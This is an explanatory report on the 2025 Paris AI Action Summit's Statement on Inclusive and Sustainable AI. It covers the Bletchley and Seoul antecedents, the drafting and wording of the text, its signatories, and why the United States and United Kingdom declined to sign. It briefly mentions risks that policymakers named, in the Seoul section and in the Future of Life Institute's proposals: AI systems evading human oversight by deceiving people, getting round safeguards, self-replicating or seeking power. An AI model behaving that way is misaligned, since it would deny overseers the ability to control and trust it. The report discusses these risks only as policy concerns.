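# The 2025 Paris Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI, and why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it

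## The summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and France's new agenda (November 2023 to January 2025)

The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris Statement) is a short declaration that governments issued on 11 February 2025, at the close of the AI Action Summit in Paris. About 60 governments and regional bodies signed it, including China. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it, although both had signed the main government texts at the two earlier summits.

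Those earlier summits took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. A fourth took place after Paris, in New Delhi in February 2026. The series has no treaty or permanent staff, so each host has largely chosen its own subject. France chose a different subject from the earlier hosts, and much of the later dispute over the Paris Statement stems from that choice.

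### What signing a declaration does

A non-binding declaration states political aims that governments share but creates no legal duties, so no court can enforce it. A government that signs one and then ignores it breaks a promise but not the law. Governments lose no legal rights by declining to sign.

Such texts can be hard to tell apart from treaties. In June 2026, Fife (2026) introduced five draft conclusions on "non-legally binding international agreements" to the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on clarifying international law. According to ICLRC, a Russian centre for international law, the conclusions are meant to help states distinguish these agreements from binding ones, not to turn one kind into the other.

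The AI summit declarations are clearly not meant as treaties. In them, governments "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" and "resolve", where treaty drafters would normally write "shall". Governments can also easily join late, as New Zealand did when it joined the Bletchley declaration almost a year after the summit.

Signing still puts a government on record and gives officials something to build on at the next meeting. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from an Oxford research group, argues that much of the summits' effect came from their regular schedule. At Seoul, for instance, companies promised to present their risk management plans in Paris, which made that summit a deadline. By the same reasoning, a declaration that sets no task or date gives officials less to work with afterwards.

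### Bletchley Park: agreement on the danger

The first summit grew out of sudden alarm about AI in the spring of 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), traces the summit to a meeting that May between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The three executives discussed existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. He announced one the following month.

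Some Conservative politicians opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. A Chinese delegation attended, and China endorsed the agreement along with the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. Ritchie and colleagues call the agreement the first joint commitment on global AI risk by all the leading AI nations.

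*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is mostly about "frontier" AI. The signatories used the word for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and for some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. Because the definition is relative, a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 would no longer do so now.

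The signatories named two sources of danger: deliberate misuse, and loss of control over systems that do not do what people intend. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. The most quoted sentence warns of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which is strong language for a text that both the United States and China signed.

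The governments' commitments were weaker than their account of the risks. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and to develop their own risk-based policies, while accepting that national approaches could differ. They also agreed to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They said developers of the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. They did not set a threshold for acceptable risk or give companies a deadline.

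On the summit's second day, ten countries and the European Union held a smaller leaders' meeting with AI companies, without China. The UK government recorded the outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023), a separate statement on governments and developers working together to test AI models. The difference between this group and the wider one, which included China, is important for understanding what came out of Seoul.

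### Seoul: two government texts and a company pledge

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three main documents with different signatories and content, though people often speak of "the Seoul agreement".

Leaders agreed the first text on 21 May, and the UK government published it as the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Its signatories were the same ten countries and the European Union that had met on the second day at Bletchley: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and backed cooperation between national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models.

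China "refrained from signing" this declaration, as Ritchie and colleagues write, but it had not belonged to the leaders' group at Bletchley either, so its absence shows little.

The ministers' statement from the following day is better evidence. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The list adds Mexico and New Zealand to the Bletchley signatories but omits China, Brazil and Ireland. According to Velasco and colleagues, the ministers' day involved all the Bletchley participants. If that is right, China took part but did not sign the statement.

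The ministers were much more specific about danger than the leaders had been. They described two AI capabilities that could pose "severe risks": giving meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, whether by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or self-replicating without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks would become severe unless mitigated, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, though they had not yet agreed on any threshold.

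The third document came from companies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, lists sixteen firms, including Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and most of the large American developers. Each firm promised to publish a safety framework by the time of the Paris summit. The framework had to say which risks the company considered intolerable, how it would check whether a model was approaching them, and what it would do if so. Each firm also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below its own limit.

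The pledge was voluntary, and each company set its own limits, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It did have results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that four more companies joined after Seoul and that twelve companies had published such policies.

So two pieces of safety work remained unfinished before the Paris summit: the governments' thresholds and the companies' frameworks. The Paris Statement's themes of inclusion and sustainability had also already appeared at Seoul, along with some of the vocabulary that later became controversial. The leaders at Seoul, including the American and British leaders, had called for "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity" and for environmentally sustainable AI. The ministers had asked developers to consider their energy use, recommended low-power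 chips, and written that the benefits of AI "should be shared equitably".

### France widens the subject

France volunteered to host the next summit and changed its name from "Safety" to "Action". Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, explained the change in a July 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), a policy forum. In her view, safety tends to focus attention on risks and so keep people off "the front foot". She added that, after two summits, people wanted to see that governments were "not just meeting to meet". She said France would take stock of the existing voluntary commitments on safety rather than seek new ones, and would move towards technical standards against which companies could publish their results.

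Officials organised the preparations around five themes, each with its own envoy and working group. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes them as follows:

- Public interest AI. France wanted a new international platform to fund and share open datasets, models and tools, especially for countries without a large AI industry of their own.
- The future of work, with an emphasis on talks between employers and unions and on a network of observatories to measure what AI does to jobs.
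- Innovation and culture, which covered the spread of AI through the economy as well as copyright and payment for creative work.
- Trust in AI. This was where safety now sat, together with cybersecurity, information manipulation and discrimination.
- Global governance, meaning how the many existing international initiatives might fit together and who gets to take part in them.

Safety had been the reason for the summit, but it was now only part of one of five themes. The French outline of the trust theme mentions serious risks from malicious use, but not systems that evade human oversight, which the ministers at Seoul had treated as a severe risk in its own right. Critics later complained that the Paris Statement had dropped safety, and the reduced emphasis was already visible before the summit opened.

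The French organisers gave three reasons for the wider agenda. The first was exclusion. By their count, only seven countries, including France, took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. Bouverot said that the conversation should not be "only for the happy few" and described hearing the same demand for computing power, data and practical training from governments and civil society groups around the world. The second reason was market concentration, because the organisers saw the control of AI by a few private firms as a threat to the sovereignty of countries with no such firms. Neither the Bletchley declaration nor the two government texts from Seoul had raised market concentration. The third reason was energy use. The organisers cited forecasts that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023, and called this trajectory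 "untenable".

These reasons were probably sincere, but they also suited France. The same press kit advertises the country's AI start-ups and its plentiful low-carbon electricity, mostly nuclear, to data-centre builders. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats attracting investment as one of the summit's goals, and France announced commitments of more than €109 billion.

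The governance theme also drew on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that UN member states adopted in September 2024. The Compact called for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel on AI. The French organisers wanted the summit to help carry out the Compact's recommendations, which tied the Paris agenda to a process open to every UN member.

India's role as co-chair of the summit fitted the same aim. It sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and jointly led the one on global governance. More than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups took part in the working groups from the summer of 2024. The summit was much larger than Bletchley, where the British hosts had capped attendance at 100. CSIS puts the Paris figure at more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries.

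### Why breadth makes precise wording harder

CSIS judges that the size of the Paris meeting made consensus "much more difficult". Any government can decline to sign a joint declaration, so drafters need wording that every participant they want to keep will accept. Each additional government brings its own objections, and the easiest way to resolve an objection is to make the wording vaguer. Adding topics has a similar effect, because a sentence about testing frontier models affects a handful of companies in a few countries, whereas sentences on copyright, energy or competition affect industries and ministries almost everywhere.

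Velasco and colleagues made this argument before the Paris summit. They pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where a clearly limited subject helped governments succeed. They warned that opening the AI summits to all countries risked "watered-down outcomes", but acknowledged that a small club of rich countries deciding for everybody else has a weak claim to legitimacy. They proposed splitting the series, with a core group negotiating on advanced AI and a much larger one discussing public benefits.

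The first two summits only partly support the argument. At Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union produced a more precise text than the eleven participants in the leaders' session had agreed the day before, so the number of participants alone does not determine how precise a text is. The subject seems to matter more, since the most precise passages from both summits concern frontier AI and a short list of dangers. Even on these subjects, greater precision may have reduced support. China signed the more general Bletchley text but not the ministers' detailed statement at Seoul, though the published documents do not show why.

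France took on both difficulties at once by involving more governments and covering more subjects. It did most of its planning, including the first working group meetings, while Joe Biden was president. Bouverot acknowledged in July 2024 that "we don't know what the result of the U.S. elections will be". By the time leaders gathered in Paris, Donald Trump had been in office for three weeks and had begun to reverse Biden's policy on AI.

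## What the Paris Statement says, how it was drafted and who signed (January and February 2025)

European Union documents give the clearest dates for the drafting of the Paris Statement. The European Commission needed the member states' consent to endorse it for the whole Union, so each step produced a document. They cover only the European side of the negotiation, and France also had to satisfy dozens of governments elsewhere.

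### The drafts

In November 2024 the Commission told the Council, where the member states' governments meet, that it intended to endorse whatever statements the summit produced, and that these would be non-binding. On 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a note dated 4 February, the Commission presented drafts to national delegations on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written feedback. It revised the text in response and submitted a "final version" on 4 February.

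Governments then had about a day to decide. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated 5 February, asked for a yes or no by noon on the 6th. Officials extended the deadline, and the vote closed just after seven that evening with every delegation in favour, as the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records. Italy voted yes but put off deciding whether to join the public interest AI platform, one of the text's main promises, because "not enough details" were available.

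Two versions from before the summit are public. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, printed a draft dated 30 January in *Leaked*. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a copy that officials sent to delegations on 7 February. Both have "XX countries" where the published text has "over 100 countries". Otherwise the main text of the Council copy differs from the published one in a single sentence. The signatories say in the Council copy that they "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", while in the published text they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums.

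The order of the versions is puzzling, because the leaked draft has the earlier date but already contains the published sentence. France may have left the old date on a later revision, or two versions may have circulated at once, with the EU's copy still containing a sentence that had been cut from the other. Either way, EU governments probably approved a sentence that the published text lacks, since the cover note of 7 February mentions only a small change to the title.

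Singh and Verdier, the two officials who led the summit's working group on governance, describe its work in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, which suggests a likely reason for dropping the claim. Over seven months, 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups mapped the areas that AI governance should cover, then compiled a review of existing initiatives from reports by the organisations running them. The rapporteurs had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to check those reports, so they did not publish the review. If the mapping sentence had stayed in the Paris Statement, readers might reasonably have asked to see the result. This connection is an inference, because Singh and Verdier do not discuss the Paris Statement's wording.

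After the summit, Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* called the final statement "identical to the leaked draft". This is true of the main text, apart from the number of countries. The version that the French presidency gave to the press, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), also has three footnotes that are missing from the leaked draft as Transformer printed it. One is already in the Council copy, so Transformer may have left it out. The other two, which name the founders of the AI platform and refer to an earlier UN process on the information society, were probably late additions. Experts' criticism of the leaked draft therefore applies equally to the text that governments signed.

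### The six paragraphs

The Statement is about two pages long. A footnote to the title restricts it to "civil applications and use of AI only", which excludes military AI. Yet in the fourth paragraph the signatories call for respect for humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

The statement's first two paragraphs are mostly preamble. The signatories link their work to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, favour "open AI models" that comply with each country's rules, and stress the "need and urgency" of helping developing countries build AI capacity.

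The third paragraph contains the six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- steering AI towards good effects on work and labour markets;
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet";
- strengthening international cooperation on governance.

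The statement does not rank these aims or give any measure of progress, but it includes three practical projects. The first is a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", meant to support shared data, models, computing power and training, and to reduce duplication between existing schemes. The second is an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, to study AI's energy use. The third is a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

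The fourth paragraph covers governance and the UN, and the fifth covers safety. The sixth lists upcoming events where the signatories might follow up, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference, which China hosts, but not the next meeting in the AI summit series. Ali Knott, a New Zealand academic who summarised the outcome in slides (Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*), observed that the text "doesn't really ensure a succession of summits".

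The verbs show how little most of these clauses ask of a signatory:

| Subject | Operative words | What a signatory has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI platform | founding members "have launched" it | Nothing, unless it is one of the nine founders |
| Energy observatory | "welcoming" | Nothing |
| Job-market observatories | "recognize the need" | Nothing specific; no government or body has the task of creating them |
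| UN dialogue and scientific panel | "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" | Help to start both, as UN members had already agreed |
| Companies' earlier safety pledges | "note" | Nothing |
| Information integrity and transparency | "will keep addressing", "continue the work" | Carry on with existing work, with no task or date |

The Statement's firmest verb is "launched", but it applies only to the platform's nine founding members, which the Élysée's footnote lists as Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. Italy could therefore sign the Statement without joining the platform. For other signatories, the strongest clause is the one supporting the dialogue and scientific panel that UN members had already promised in the Global Digital Compact. Repeating that promise at a leaders' summit gave it some political backing, but the signatories added no deadline,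 budget or design for either body.

The French version is slightly stronger than the English in one place. The English text has the summit "welcoming" an energy observatory, while the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) uses "créer" (to create). The French text is marked as a translation from English, so governments probably negotiated the weaker verb.

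### What the main terms leave open

The Statement does not define any of its four central ideas, so readers have to infer their meaning from the surrounding clauses.

"Open" has at least two meanings in the statement. The first paragraph applies it to AI models, where the technical term ordinarily means that developers let others download and adapt their models. The list of priorities applies it to AI in general, and the French translators wrote "ouverte à tous", open to everyone, which refers to access. A company could satisfy the second meaning by offering a cheap service in many countries while keeping its model entirely private. The drafters did not say how much of a model its developer must release, and the condition that open models comply with each country's own rules leaves governments free to restrict them.

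In the statement, "inclusive" refers mainly to including poorer countries. The signatories connect the word with digital divides, inequality and technical assistance, and the fourth paragraph adds gender equality and linguistic diversity to the subjects for "global reflection". The word also describes the process, in which companies and civil society take part alongside governments. The text does not specify which countries or groups should get help first, or who would pay.

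The energy observatory gives "sustainable" its most concrete meaning. The signatories also mention sharing knowledge to encourage investment in sustainable hardware, infrastructure and models, but they apply the same word to economic growth and development, where it has little to do with electricity. They set no limit on energy use or emissions and do not ask companies to report them.

The clause on market concentration says governments should help innovation by "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development", which, without a comma, could mean that concentration drives recovery. The French version makes clear that avoiding concentration supports industrial recovery. Neither version specifies the market, which could be chips, cloud computing, AI models or the products that companies build on them. A government with a dominant chip-maker and a government that wants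 to break one up could both accept the clause.

Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, told Euronews that the terms "sustainable" and "inclusive" were "devoid of any meaning" without a shared understanding of them, and she doubted that governments had one (Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*). She blamed the search for the "smallest common denominator" among so many countries.

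### Who signed

Published counts of the signatories vary because the list changed. The Élysée's first press copy has 73 numbered entries. Of these, 58 are for countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list contains 57 countries. The other 15 entries are organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po.

The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, adding Cambodia and removing a duplicate entry for Estonia. It keeps only two organisations, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's French version has the same list. Removing companies, universities and campaign groups made the Statement look more like an agreement between governments, but neither list comes with an official explanation for the change.

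The number then rose again. By 13 February, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) reported 61 countries plus the two regional bodies, and a later copy on the Icelandic government's site has the same totals. Iceland is missing from the 58-country list, so it was probably one of the additions. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories, which would mean 62 countries if it included the same two bodies. Late sign-ups, like New Zealand's to the Bletchley declaration, most likely explain the growth. "About 60" is therefore safer than any exact figure.

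All 27 EU member states signed individually, making up almost half of the 58 countries on the list. Seven African countries (Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and four Latin American countries (Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay) also signed. Both regions were better represented than at Bletchley, where three African and two Latin American countries endorsed the declaration. More than 40 of the countries that sent participants to Paris did not sign.

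Six of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley declaration at the 2023 summit are missing from the 58-country list: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, wrote that "multiple other countries" from the Bletchley process had "refused to sign", but did not name them. A country's absence from the list does not prove that it refused, because its government might have sent no one with authority to sign or might have needed more time.

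### The dispute over safety

The fifth paragraph is the only one mainly about safety. In it, the signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments from them, and promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which is the only place in the Statement where the word "risk" appears in any form. The Statement does not mention frontier AI, biological or chemical weapons, systems that evade human control, or the risk thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul. As Knott pointed out, it also omits the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley and that came out only days before the summit.

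The limit to civil uses does not explain these gaps. According to the footnote, the earlier summits had the same limit, and their participants still wrote about misuse and loss of control.

Safety researchers and campaigners harshly criticised the text. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", as Transformer reported. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI described the leaked draft as "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, said it contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems.

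In *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked France to establish "red lines" on five risks: AI that replicates or improves itself, seeks power, helps to develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. The institute also wanted leading companies to accept independent checks of their systems, and governments to set clear standards for auditing them. The Statement includes none of these proposals. The institute published its final recommendations on 6 February, the day the EU approved the text, which was too late to change it, but it had sent France an interim version in November. CSIS reports that the institute later urged countries not to sign.

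Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement the company published. He asked for fuller discussion of security risks, including misuse by non-state groups and the "autonomous risks" of powerful systems. Commentators often group him with the Paris Statement's critics, but he did not comment on its wording. He also welcomed the safety plans that companies had committed to before the summit. Through these plans, some of the work begun at Seoul continued outside the Statement.

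In *The Paris AI Summit*, an article from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green thought the change of subject was overdue. They called the Statement a "welcome shift" from the earlier summits' focus on existential threats to what they saw as more widely shared concerns, such as human rights, sustainability and the future of work. They also valued its priority on market concentration, since a few powerful companies already dominate the AI economy. Like Amodei, they described Paris as a missed opportunity, but their reason was that democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

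Anne Bouverot, one of the French organisers, made a related case. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," she said, adding that AI also offered a "very real opportunity" (The News International, 2025). Transformer reported that she had gone further, dismissing catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence".

The case for a wider agenda is strong, but it does not justify leaving severe risks out. Ministers at Seoul had covered both in a single statement. Bouverot's claim about evidence was also hard to defend in the week after 96 experts published the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the report, said proof of additional risks such as biological attacks and cyberattacks was "steadily appearing".

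The Statement also disappointed people mainly concerned about harm that AI already causes. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Euronews that it did not "adequately speak to the sort of real-world risks and harms" that researchers had seen in recent years. He wanted more on the unequal terms between large technology companies and smaller countries, including access to computing power, which was meant to be a strength of the French agenda. Galissaire complained that the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights. The energy observatory was better received. Galissaire looked forward to its results, and Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, called it an "important step forward".

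## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign (February to July 2025)

The two governments declined to sign on the same day. British ministers gave reasons and repeated them for five months, but the US government "did not immediately explain its reason", according to the Reuters report *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill. Most accounts of American motives therefore rely on unnamed sources or on a speech by Vice President JD Vance that does not mention the Paris Statement.

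### American policy in January 2025

Donald Trump signed several relevant orders on 20 January, the day he took office. One of them, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI safety and dozens of others on subjects such as racial equity and climate change. In its opening section, Trump accused diversity programmes of corrupting American institutions and blamed "climate extremism" for inflation.

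Trump's second order, *Ending Radical and Wasteful Government DEI Programs and Preferencing* (Federal Register, 2025), gave agencies sixty days to close their offices for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and for "environmental justice". A third, *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements, Executive Order 14162* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the United States to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement.

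Trump issued his own AI order on 23 January. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It gave advisers 180 days, until late July, to write an action plan, so at the time of the Paris summit the administration had a goal for AI but had not yet worked out a detailed policy.

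None of these orders barred the government from signing the Paris Statement. The DEI order dealt with federal offices, jobs, grants and contracts, while "inclusive" in the Statement refers mainly to including poorer countries. Even so, American officials had reason to hesitate over a text with "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title.

The timing made agreement harder. The text was nearly final by 4 February, so the new administration had about two weeks to influence it. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast*, published on 10 February, noted that the Biden administration had helped to shape the draft and cited unnamed sources who thought the United States was unlikely to sign the current version. Washington was therefore leaning towards refusal before Vance spoke.

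### Vance's speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on 11 February. Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) has the full transcript. He began by saying that he would talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and then made four points.

The first was that the United States led the world in AI and would keep its lead. Vance promised that the most powerful systems would be built there, with chips designed and made in America, and that the United States would be the "partner of choice" for other countries. He said it did not want to "go it alone", but that cooperation depended on international rules that helped AI develop rather than strangled it.

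Vance's second point was that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. His main examples came from EU digital law. He said that the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, forced American companies to take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He also complained that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, imposed endless compliance costs on smaller firms, some of which had blocked European users. He said that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that".

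Vance also argued that established companies often ask for safety rules to protect themselves. A large firm can absorb the cost of an expensive rule more easily than a start-up can, so the rule may keep competitors out. In his view, governments should therefore ask whether a regulation that a "massive incumbent" wants would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is a good reason to examine who gains from a rule, but it does not show that the rule is unnecessary. The argument also does not apply to many of the people who wanted firmer safety commitments in Paris, who were academics and campaigners with no market position to defend.

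Vance's third point was that AI must be free from ideological bias. He mocked image generators that had shown George Washington as black, and promised that American AI systems would never restrict citizens' free speech. He then said that "authoritarian regimes" used AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and warned other governments that partnering with them "never pays off in the long-term". He cited subsidised security cameras and 5G equipment as examples, and said such partnerships meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

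Vance did not name China, but *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) treats his warning as a veiled reference to it. China signed the Paris Statement, but the warning is weak evidence that this was a reason for the American refusal. Vance was talking about buying technology and letting a hostile government into a country's networks, which is very different from signing the same declaration. The United States had signed the Bletchley declaration alongside China, though under Biden.

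Finally, Vance promised a "pro-worker growth path". He said AI would make people more productive and "never replace human beings", and that American workers would have a say in major policy decisions.

He did not mention the Paris Statement or say whether the United States would sign it. He also did not discuss the United Nations, climate change or the gap between rich and poor countries. He came closest to commenting on the summit's results when he said he would like to see a "deregulatory flavor" in its conversations.

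Commentators nevertheless treated the speech as an explanation. Hallam, writing for the German broadcaster DW, explained the US refusal by quoting Vance's objections to regulation and bias. Tasioulas and colleagues thought the speech offered "insights" into the refusal. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation. That is a fair description of the speech, but the Paris Statement does not regulate anything, so a government could sign it and still oppose every European law that Vance criticised.

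### The speech compared with the text

The table sets Vance's remarks against the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published.

| Subject | Paris Statement | Vance's speech | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| International governance | Supports a UN dialogue and scientific panel, and refers to existing international frameworks | Wants international rules that help AI to develop; does not discuss the UN | Clash, mostly of emphasis |
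| Inclusion | Wants to reduce digital divides and help developing countries; mentions gender equality and linguistic diversity | Attacks "ahistorical social agendas" in AI | Clash, partly over vocabulary |
| Sustainability | Welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use | Wants more reliable power and complains that allies are driving it off their grids | Clash of priorities |
| Information | Promises to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" | Objects to governments policing misinformation | Direct clash |
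| Large firms | Wants to avoid market concentration | Warns against domination by "massive players" | Shared concern, different remedies |
| Jobs | Wants AI to improve work, skills and dialogue between employers and workers | Wants higher wages and better training, with business and labour working together | Broad agreement |
| Safety | Commends the earlier summits but adds almost nothing | Dismisses "hand-wringing about safety" | Little left to dispute |

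The sharpest conflict is over information integrity. Vance said governments should not prevent adults from reading opinions that officials consider misinformation. Press accounts of the American objections focus on other clauses, so the one on information integrity may have played no part in the decision.

Vance's position on large firms overlapped only partly with the Statement's. He wanted to address concentration through lighter regulation, and he was hostile to foreign governments that might act against American companies. A European competition authority could have cited the Statement's clause on concentration to support such action.

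Still, the disagreement between France and the United States was narrower than Vance's tone suggested. CSIS judged that the Trump administration "clearly agrees" with President Emmanuel Macron's shift in focus from rights and risks to investment and opportunity. After Vance had left, Macron also told the summit that he wanted to cut red tape, although he defended some regulation as necessary for public trust.

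### What the press reported about the American objections

Several accounts say the United States tried to change the text. The Times reported on the first day of the summit that Washington had stipulated that the text not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations, according to an article published by RUSI. A later Times report, reproduced by Storyfa, says the United States had pushed to remove language about "open, inclusive" and sustainable AI and about "international frameworks". CSIS adds diversity to the list and says Washington "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism.

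If the first Times report was accurate, the published text met only one of the three demands. It does not mention existential risk, but the leaked draft dated 30 January had already left that out, so this may not have been a concession to Washington. It kept the references to the environment and the UN. France would have found these hard to remove, because sustainability was in the title and the UN dialogue and panel were among the few things that signatories clearly supported.

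These reported objections fit the January orders much better than a general objection to regulation would, especially on environmental language and international institutions, both of which Trump had attacked since taking office. The most likely explanation is that American officials rejected the wording and France would not change it enough. This is an inference, since Axios did not name its sources and Vance did not confirm any of the objections. Both the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, so the United States was not opposed to every AI summit declaration.

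### What British ministers said

The British explanation developed during 11 February. A Press Association story in LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) reports that at lunchtime the prime minister's spokesman declined to comment on "live" discussions and said only that Britain would sign initiatives in its national interest. An early BBC story, preserved in OODA Loop's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, reported Downing Street as saying that it "hadn't been able to agree all parts" of the text, without identifying those parts.

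By late afternoon, a spokesman had given a fuller answer, reported in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). He said that the declaration "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". He also said that it did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", and added, "This isn't about the US."

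Ministers kept to this position:

- That evening Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, said there were areas that "we didn't quite agree with", as Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported for the news service MLex.
- On 12 February, Sky News asked the communities minister, Alex Norris, whether Britain had sided with the new American administration. In LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025) he replied: "No (…) that's not how we make decisions."
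- On 26 February, Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the points about governance and national security. A parliamentary question had also asked whether the government would propose amendments, but he did not answer that part.
- On 7 March, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security but had failed to reach agreement on every part.
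- On 24 July, Twycross (2025), a minister at the culture department, repeated the February reasons almost word for word in a letter to Lord Effingham, who had raised the matter in the House of Lords.

This consistency is some evidence for Britain's stated reasons, although ministers usually repeat an agreed line. None of the statements identifies a clause that Britain wanted to remove or includes wording that it wanted to add.

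Britain did support other texts in Paris, and ministers listed agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) names the United Kingdom among ten governments supporting the Coalition for Sustainable AI. France founded the coalition with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union. Its 91 initial partners included American companies such as Nvidia, IBM and Salesforce, but the American government was not among its supporters.

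Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis led by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The British government evidently did not object in principle to environmental language, UN involvement or signing AI documents with France.

### Did Britain have a real security objection?

The British complaint fits the text, which contains little on national security or on how the UN dialogue and panel would work.

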